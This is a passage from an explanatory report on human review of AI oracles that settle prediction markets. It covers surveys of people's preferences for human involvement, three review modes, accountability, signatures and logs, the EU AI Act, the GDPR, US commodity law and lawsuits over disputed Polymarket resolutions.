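The most detailed recent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked each job seeker to choose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems' features varied at random, including how many qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change in a feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

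| Change to the hiring system | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get an explanation | 12.8 |
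| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Because the error rate varied separately, these results show that people want a human involved even if it makes the system no more accurate. They also valued the right to a human review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If they valued it only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued it more at 30%. Wang and colleagues think the right may express respect for the applicant, but they also suggest that applicants may trust the review less as errors increase, which could hide a growing need for it.

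The study is limited because its choices were hypothetical and its appeals cost nothing and caused no delay, unlike a four-day dispute on Polymarket. Wang and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment on loans in which adding a human supervisor had no effect on perceived fairness. People may care less about having a human supervise the decision than about having a human make it.

Other recent studies mostly had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an online experiment, 264 participants rated a legal decision as less fair when they believed an AI had made it, but rated a joint human-AI decision about as fair as a human one. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports that human discretion and openness about the algorithm both raised the perceived legitimacy of child protection decisions, more so among public administrators than among citizens. In *Balancing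 Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk for public services. OwnYourAI's summary of the study, published under the same title, reports no significant differences in the ratings, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement and the chance to appeal.

None of these experiments compares all three modes of reviewing an oracle. The system in which the AI suggests and a human decides is close to manual override. The system in which the AI rejects some applicants on its own resembles escalation, since a person sees only some of the cases. It scored just 3 points lower than having a human decide every case. But the AI's rejections were final, whereas escalation sends people the cases on which several models disagree. No participant judged a vote shared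 between people and AI agents, and none had money at stake in the outcome.

### What each mode adds and takes away

Manual override does the most to give both sides a hearing. One person can read their arguments, write down reasons and treat every query the same way. It is also the mode closest to what participants in the experiments liked best. But it weakens prior consent, because traders cannot know how the reviewer will interpret "permanent", and it makes impartiality depend on a single person. Publishing past rulings would help with both problems, since a reviewer who departed from them would have to explain why.

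Human reviewers can make a very accurate AI oracle less accurate, yet customers may still want them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people favour strong human control partly because they believe it makes decisions more accurate. An operator that advertises its reviewers while knowing they make the answers worse gains acceptance it does not deserve.

Assisted validation makes it harder for one biased person to decide a query, and traders can know the voting rule in advance. It is less helpful for giving reasons, because members who vote for the same answer may have different grounds for it. It also suits value judgements poorly if agents hold most of the seats. In the earlier committee of seven agents and two people, the agents could find that a company had behaved unethically without any human votes. The argument for human judgement would not support that answer, even though the operator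 could truthfully advertise that people took part. Requiring separate majorities of people and agents would solve this but cause more deadlocks.

Escalation keeps the procedure predictable on routine queries and leaves reviewers more time to hear arguments and give reasons on the rest. Its weakness is unequal treatment. Suppose the agents misread the rules in two markets, and a trader in each stands to lose as a result. In the first market, one agent dissents, so a person hears the case and corrects the answer. In the second, all the agents make the same mistake, and the trader loses without a hearing. In Kota's data, more than half of the majority's wrong answers were unanimous.

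Different treatment can be fair. Courts also give simple cases a shorter procedure, and a trader who would have lost anyway suffers little from missing a hearing. But the difference needs a reason that the losing trader could accept. Agreement among the agents is a fair reason if they are almost always right when they agree. It is a poor reason when a question has two defensible answers, because the agents may share a bias toward one of them. Whether Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit would have been just as disputed if five agents had all called it one. Operators could mark such questions for human review when the market opens, whatever the agents later answer.

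Operators could also let the losing side ask for a review. This would give every trader the same right, even if few used it, and would resemble the appeal that job seekers valued in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But a trader with $100 at stake wouldn't risk a $750 bond like Polymarket's, so the operator would have to scale the bond to the trader's stake or let traders share it, as Kleros does with its appeal fees.

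## Who answers for a wrong result

The right to ask for a review does little for a losing trader if nobody has to answer for the mistake that the review uncovers. An oracle is accountable if an identifiable party must explain its decisions and can suffer consequences for them. A trader who has lost money to a wrong answer can test this with four questions:

1. Can anyone trace the decision to a particular person or company?
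2. Must that person or company give reasons?
3. Can the trader get the answer corrected or the loss made good?
4. Can anyone penalise whoever decided?

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, made reasons and consequences central to his definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Correction needs a separate test because an operator can name, question and fine the person responsible without the trader getting their money back.

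### The trade-agreement market, settled wrongly

Suppose the contract paid the holders of "signed", but the negotiators had only initialled the text and the right answer was "delayed". Under manual override, the reviewer approved the agents' wrong answer. Under assisted validation, all five agents and one of the four people voted for "signed", giving it the six votes it needed. Under escalation, either the agents agreed closely enough to settle the query themselves, or they disagreed and the reviewer chose the wrong answer.

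| | Manual override | Assisted validation | Escalation, agents agreed | Escalation, reviewer decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The reviewer | Six voters | The agents, as set up by the operator | The reviewer |
| Who can give reasons? | The reviewer | Each voter, perhaps with different reasons | The operator, from the agents' written arguments | The reviewer |
| Who could correct it? | A second reviewer | A new committee | A person seeing the case for the first time | A second reviewer or a larger jury |
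| Who could pay a penalty? | The reviewer or the operator | Six voters, each for a share | The agents' backers or the operator | The reviewer or the operator |

Manual override makes it easiest to trace a decision and get reasons for it, but only if the reviewer is identified. If anonymous token holders in a DAO review the answers, the decision can be traced only to a list of wallets.

Assisted validation divides the blame for a wrong result between the person who completed the quorum and the agents' operators. The person can rightly say that five agents had already voted for "signed", and the operators can rightly reply that the vote would have failed without that person.

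Supra acknowledges that it is unclear who is legally responsible when a contract acts on a faulty AI answer, and that sharing a decision among many agents makes fault harder to assign. When the agents settle a query without human review, the operator is the obvious party to hold responsible because it chose the models, the sources and the threshold, but it may not be legally responsible.

Whether a wrong result can be corrected depends more on timing than on the mode of review. After finality, a contract usually cannot take money back from the winners' wallets, so somebody else has to compensate the losers. Polymarket sometimes does this. According to PolymarketGuide, the resolution typically stands, and Polymarket may refund what traders on the losing side paid for their shares, on terms it sets. A trader who had bought 1,000 shares at 20 cents each would get $200 from such a refund, but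 $1,000 from a correct resolution. In June 2024, Polymarket announced that UMA had wrongly resolved a market about Barron Trump and the cryptocurrency DJT, and promised a solution.

Penalties don't necessarily help the loser either. In Supra's design, the deposits at risk come from the agents or from outside backers. Losing a deposit doesn't affect a model, but the risk gives the people who put up the money a reason to back better agents. Forfeited deposits go to successful challengers and towards rewards for other agents, and Supra sets nothing aside for the holders of "delayed".

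UMA penalizes voters in the minority, even if they are right. If most voters wrongly chose "signed", those who correctly chose "delayed" would pay the penalty.

### What a threshold signature leaves out

Tracing a mixed vote takes extra work, because a threshold signature proves that enough members signed but need not show which ones. With BLS, the type Supra prefers, any six of the nine members produce the same signature. Each of the 84 possible groups of six includes at least one person, because there are only five agents, and at least two agents, because there are only four people. The signature reveals nothing more about who signed, so each of the four people could deny having voted for "signed".

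The individual signatures that Supra suggests for its agents would close this gap, and the system could compress them so that checking them takes little computation. Designers of a quorum that mixes agents and humans would have to extend these signatures to the human members. They would also need the signatures to enforce penalties, since Supra wants to fine agents according to how they voted and the threshold signature doesn't show how each one voted.

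Individual signatures on the final answer are still not enough, because they don't distinguish a member who voted against "signed" from one who never turned up. Members should therefore sign their votes, including votes against and abstentions.

Publishing who voted for what would also show traders whom to bribe or threaten next time. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes a scheme that hides the signers from the public but reveals them to anyone with a special tracing key. An oracle's operator could give that key to an independent auditor. The auditor would also need to know who holds each signing key, since a signature identifies only the key.

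### What a useful log would hold

Signatures show who voted, but an investigation also needs to know what the voters saw and did. For the trade-agreement market under manual override, a useful log might look like this:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The AI answer before review | "Signed", by four votes to one, with the version of each model | Whether the error came from the agents or the reviewer |
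| The evidence | Saved copies of the ministry's photograph and the market's rules | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the error |
| The human change | None: the reviewer approved the answer | Whether the reviewer used the power to amend |
| The reasons | "The photograph shows both sides signing" | Whether the reviewer misread the facts or the rules |
| The time | Opened at 21:04:10, approved at 21:04:39 | Whether the reviewer had time to check |

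The log has to cover approvals as well as changes, because the most damaging mistake here was an approval. It has to include copies of web pages instead of links, since the ministry may replace the photograph on Saturday. For the model versions, it could refer to Supra's planned public registry of agents, which would record every change to a deployed model.

The operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry on the blockchain before the payout. Anyone could then check that the entry hadn't been changed, although it might have been false or incomplete from the start. The reasons recorded in an entry deserve the most suspicion, because a reviewer may invent them after deciding, and an agent's written argument may not be what produced its answer.

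### When the reviewer takes the blame

The reviewer in this log spent 29 seconds on the answer, which is the average time available to someone who has to check 1,000 answers in an eight-hour day. The reviewer approved a wrong answer and gave a bad reason for it, so the log would make them easy to blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Operators took much of the blame for failing to notice an open valve, but the light on their control panel showed only that the valve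 had received the command to close.

Manual override can easily create a crumple zone, because it puts one named person between the agents and the payout. Naming one reviewer makes the decision easy to trace, but that reviewer can easily be blamed for someone else's failure. In the example, the operator set the reviewer's workload, and hiring more reviewers would have prevented more errors than punishing this one.

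However, blaming the reviewer is fair if they could have caught the mistake with the time, information and powers they had. The Quebec arbitrator whose award relied on invented legal authorities, for example, could have looked them up before signing, and so was not a crumple zone.

Ben Green, who co-wrote the 2019 experiment on predicting how defendants would behave, objects to requiring human oversight more broadly. He examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because agencies can justify flawed algorithms with a safeguard that doesn't work. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

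An oracle's operator could exploit an override in this way by keeping agents that do badly on questions about companies, advertising that a person checks every answer, and blaming the reviewer when an answer turns out wrong. Under Green's standard, the operator would first have to show how many wrong answers its reviewers correct and how many right answers they make wrong.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that poor working conditions cause many of these failures. An operator could give reviewers enough time for each query, let them search for new sources, and allow them to hold a payout without losing pay for being slow. This is a good answer to Elish. A reviewer who has these conditions and still approves "signed" without reading the rules deserves much of the blame.

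It only partly answers Green, because good conditions do not guarantee good reviews. The pathologists in the experiment on tumour cells sometimes gave up correct answers even without time pressure. Operators therefore have to test their reviewers as well as support them, and pay for the time that reviews take. An operator that employs one reviewer for 1,000 answers a day should not claim that a person checks them all.

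### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to putting this reply into law. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, although a regulator could count it as support. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

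The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed on in 2026, postpones these duties. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the start moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Annex III does not mention prediction markets, so Article 14 is only a model for them. Annex III does cover AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. This may include one of Supra's examples, in which a client says that a software developer's prototype doesn't meet the specification, and a committee of agents decides whether to release or refund the payment.

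Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing of personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

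In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for an operator to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each answer. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a person's credit score. A lender had then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

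SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the ruling applies only by analogy to a reviewer inside an oracle. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities address that case more directly. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer with 29 seconds would probably fail this standard if approval were a formality.

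Article 22 probably doesn't cover the trade-agreement market, because the agents base their decisions on press releases rather than personal data about the traders. It is more likely to cover an oracle that decides an individual farmer's drought claim from data about the farm.

Neither law would do much to help someone recover a lost bet. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

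### What US law requires

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that list event contracts, including Kalshi. ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) reported in October on a CFTC rule and a further proposal on these contracts. At the time, states, the National Football League and others were urging the Supreme Court to review sports contracts.

The Commodity Exchange Act, an older statute, sets the basic duties on settlement. An exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and a contract that pays out based on an easily faked source could fail this test. The exchange must also minimise conflicts of interest in its decisions, have rules for resolving disputes and keep records for five years. It still has these duties if it uses an AI oracle, but they do not require a person to check the oracle's answers.

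The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three oracles.

| What the oracle decides | Article 14, AI Act | Article 22, GDPR | Commodity Exchange Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market on the trade agreement | No | Probably not | Yes, on a CFTC-regulated exchange |
| An individual farmer's drought claim | No; the insurance entry covers only life and health | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | No, if it is ordinary insurance |
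| The developer's payment dispute | Probably, as dispute resolution | Possibly, if it relies on personal data | No |

Polymarket's international platform has tried to stay outside the CFTC's reach. ReadOn's *Strange Judges* reports that Polymarket settled with the agency in 2022 over allegations that it had broken US trading rules. It moved its disputes to UMA the same year. Chepkova explains that the move strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the agency's jurisdiction. Leaving disputes to token holders may therefore have made Polymarket less accountable to regulators as well as to traders. The investor Nic Carter told the *Wall Street Journal* that resolving disputes "should be Polymarket's responsibility", not that of anonymous token holders.

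### The lawsuit over the Strategy market

Traders who cannot get a correction from the platform may go to court. In one case, Kalshi and Polymarket settled a similar question differently. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Steptoe, warns that losing traders may turn to regulators or the courts, alone or in a class action.

After the Strategy ruling, two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued on 3 July 2026 in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, the defendants are the two companies that do business as Polymarket, its founder Shayne Coplan and its marketing chief Matthew Modabber. UMA's voters are not defendants, and they would be hard to sue because most are anonymous.

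The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) explains that the market's rules named information from Strategy as the main source for the answer, and that Strategy reported the sale in an official filing. The traders, who both held "Yes" shares, say Polymarket then added a requirement for public confirmation by the deadline. They argue that such a market controls the payout instead of seeking the truth.

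The plaintiffs accuse Polymarket of breach of contract, unjust enrichment, deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the $1 that each share would have paid, triple damages and an injunction. A refund like those Polymarket has given before would return only what they paid for the shares.

The traders can point to Polymarket's own rule against changing a question's intent. Polymarket could reply that its note explained what the question had always meant. The dispute is harder to settle because the token holders gave no joint explanation of their ruling that a court could examine. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that some of them defended it in individual comments on Discord, saying the announcement came after the deadline.

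Polymarket may also rely on its terms of use. ReadOn quotes a clause under which the platform "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". The clause may help if UMA's voters are at fault. It is a weaker defence against the claim that Polymarket itself changed the rules, and courts are often reluctant to let a company disclaim responsibility for deliberate wrongdoing.

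Polymarket had not publicly responded when The Defiant reported on the suit. On 9 July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a new lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated. That allegation may be harder to prove than a change to the rules, because the voters' motives, unlike the note, are not public.

Polymarket did not visibly lose business over the disputes. Its main platform handled $10.7 billion in trading in June, a monthly record according to The Block's data, even though UMA settled the Strategy and Iran markets against many angry traders that month. The threat of losing customers may therefore do little to discipline a platform that settles markets badly.

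The operator of an AI oracle could put a similar clause in its terms and refer losing traders to the agents or the reviewers. It could instead promise to pay the rightful winners after a proven error and set aside part of its fees for this. The promise would cost about $2 for every $100 in payouts if 2% of the money went to the wrong side, and about 10 cents if 0.1% did.
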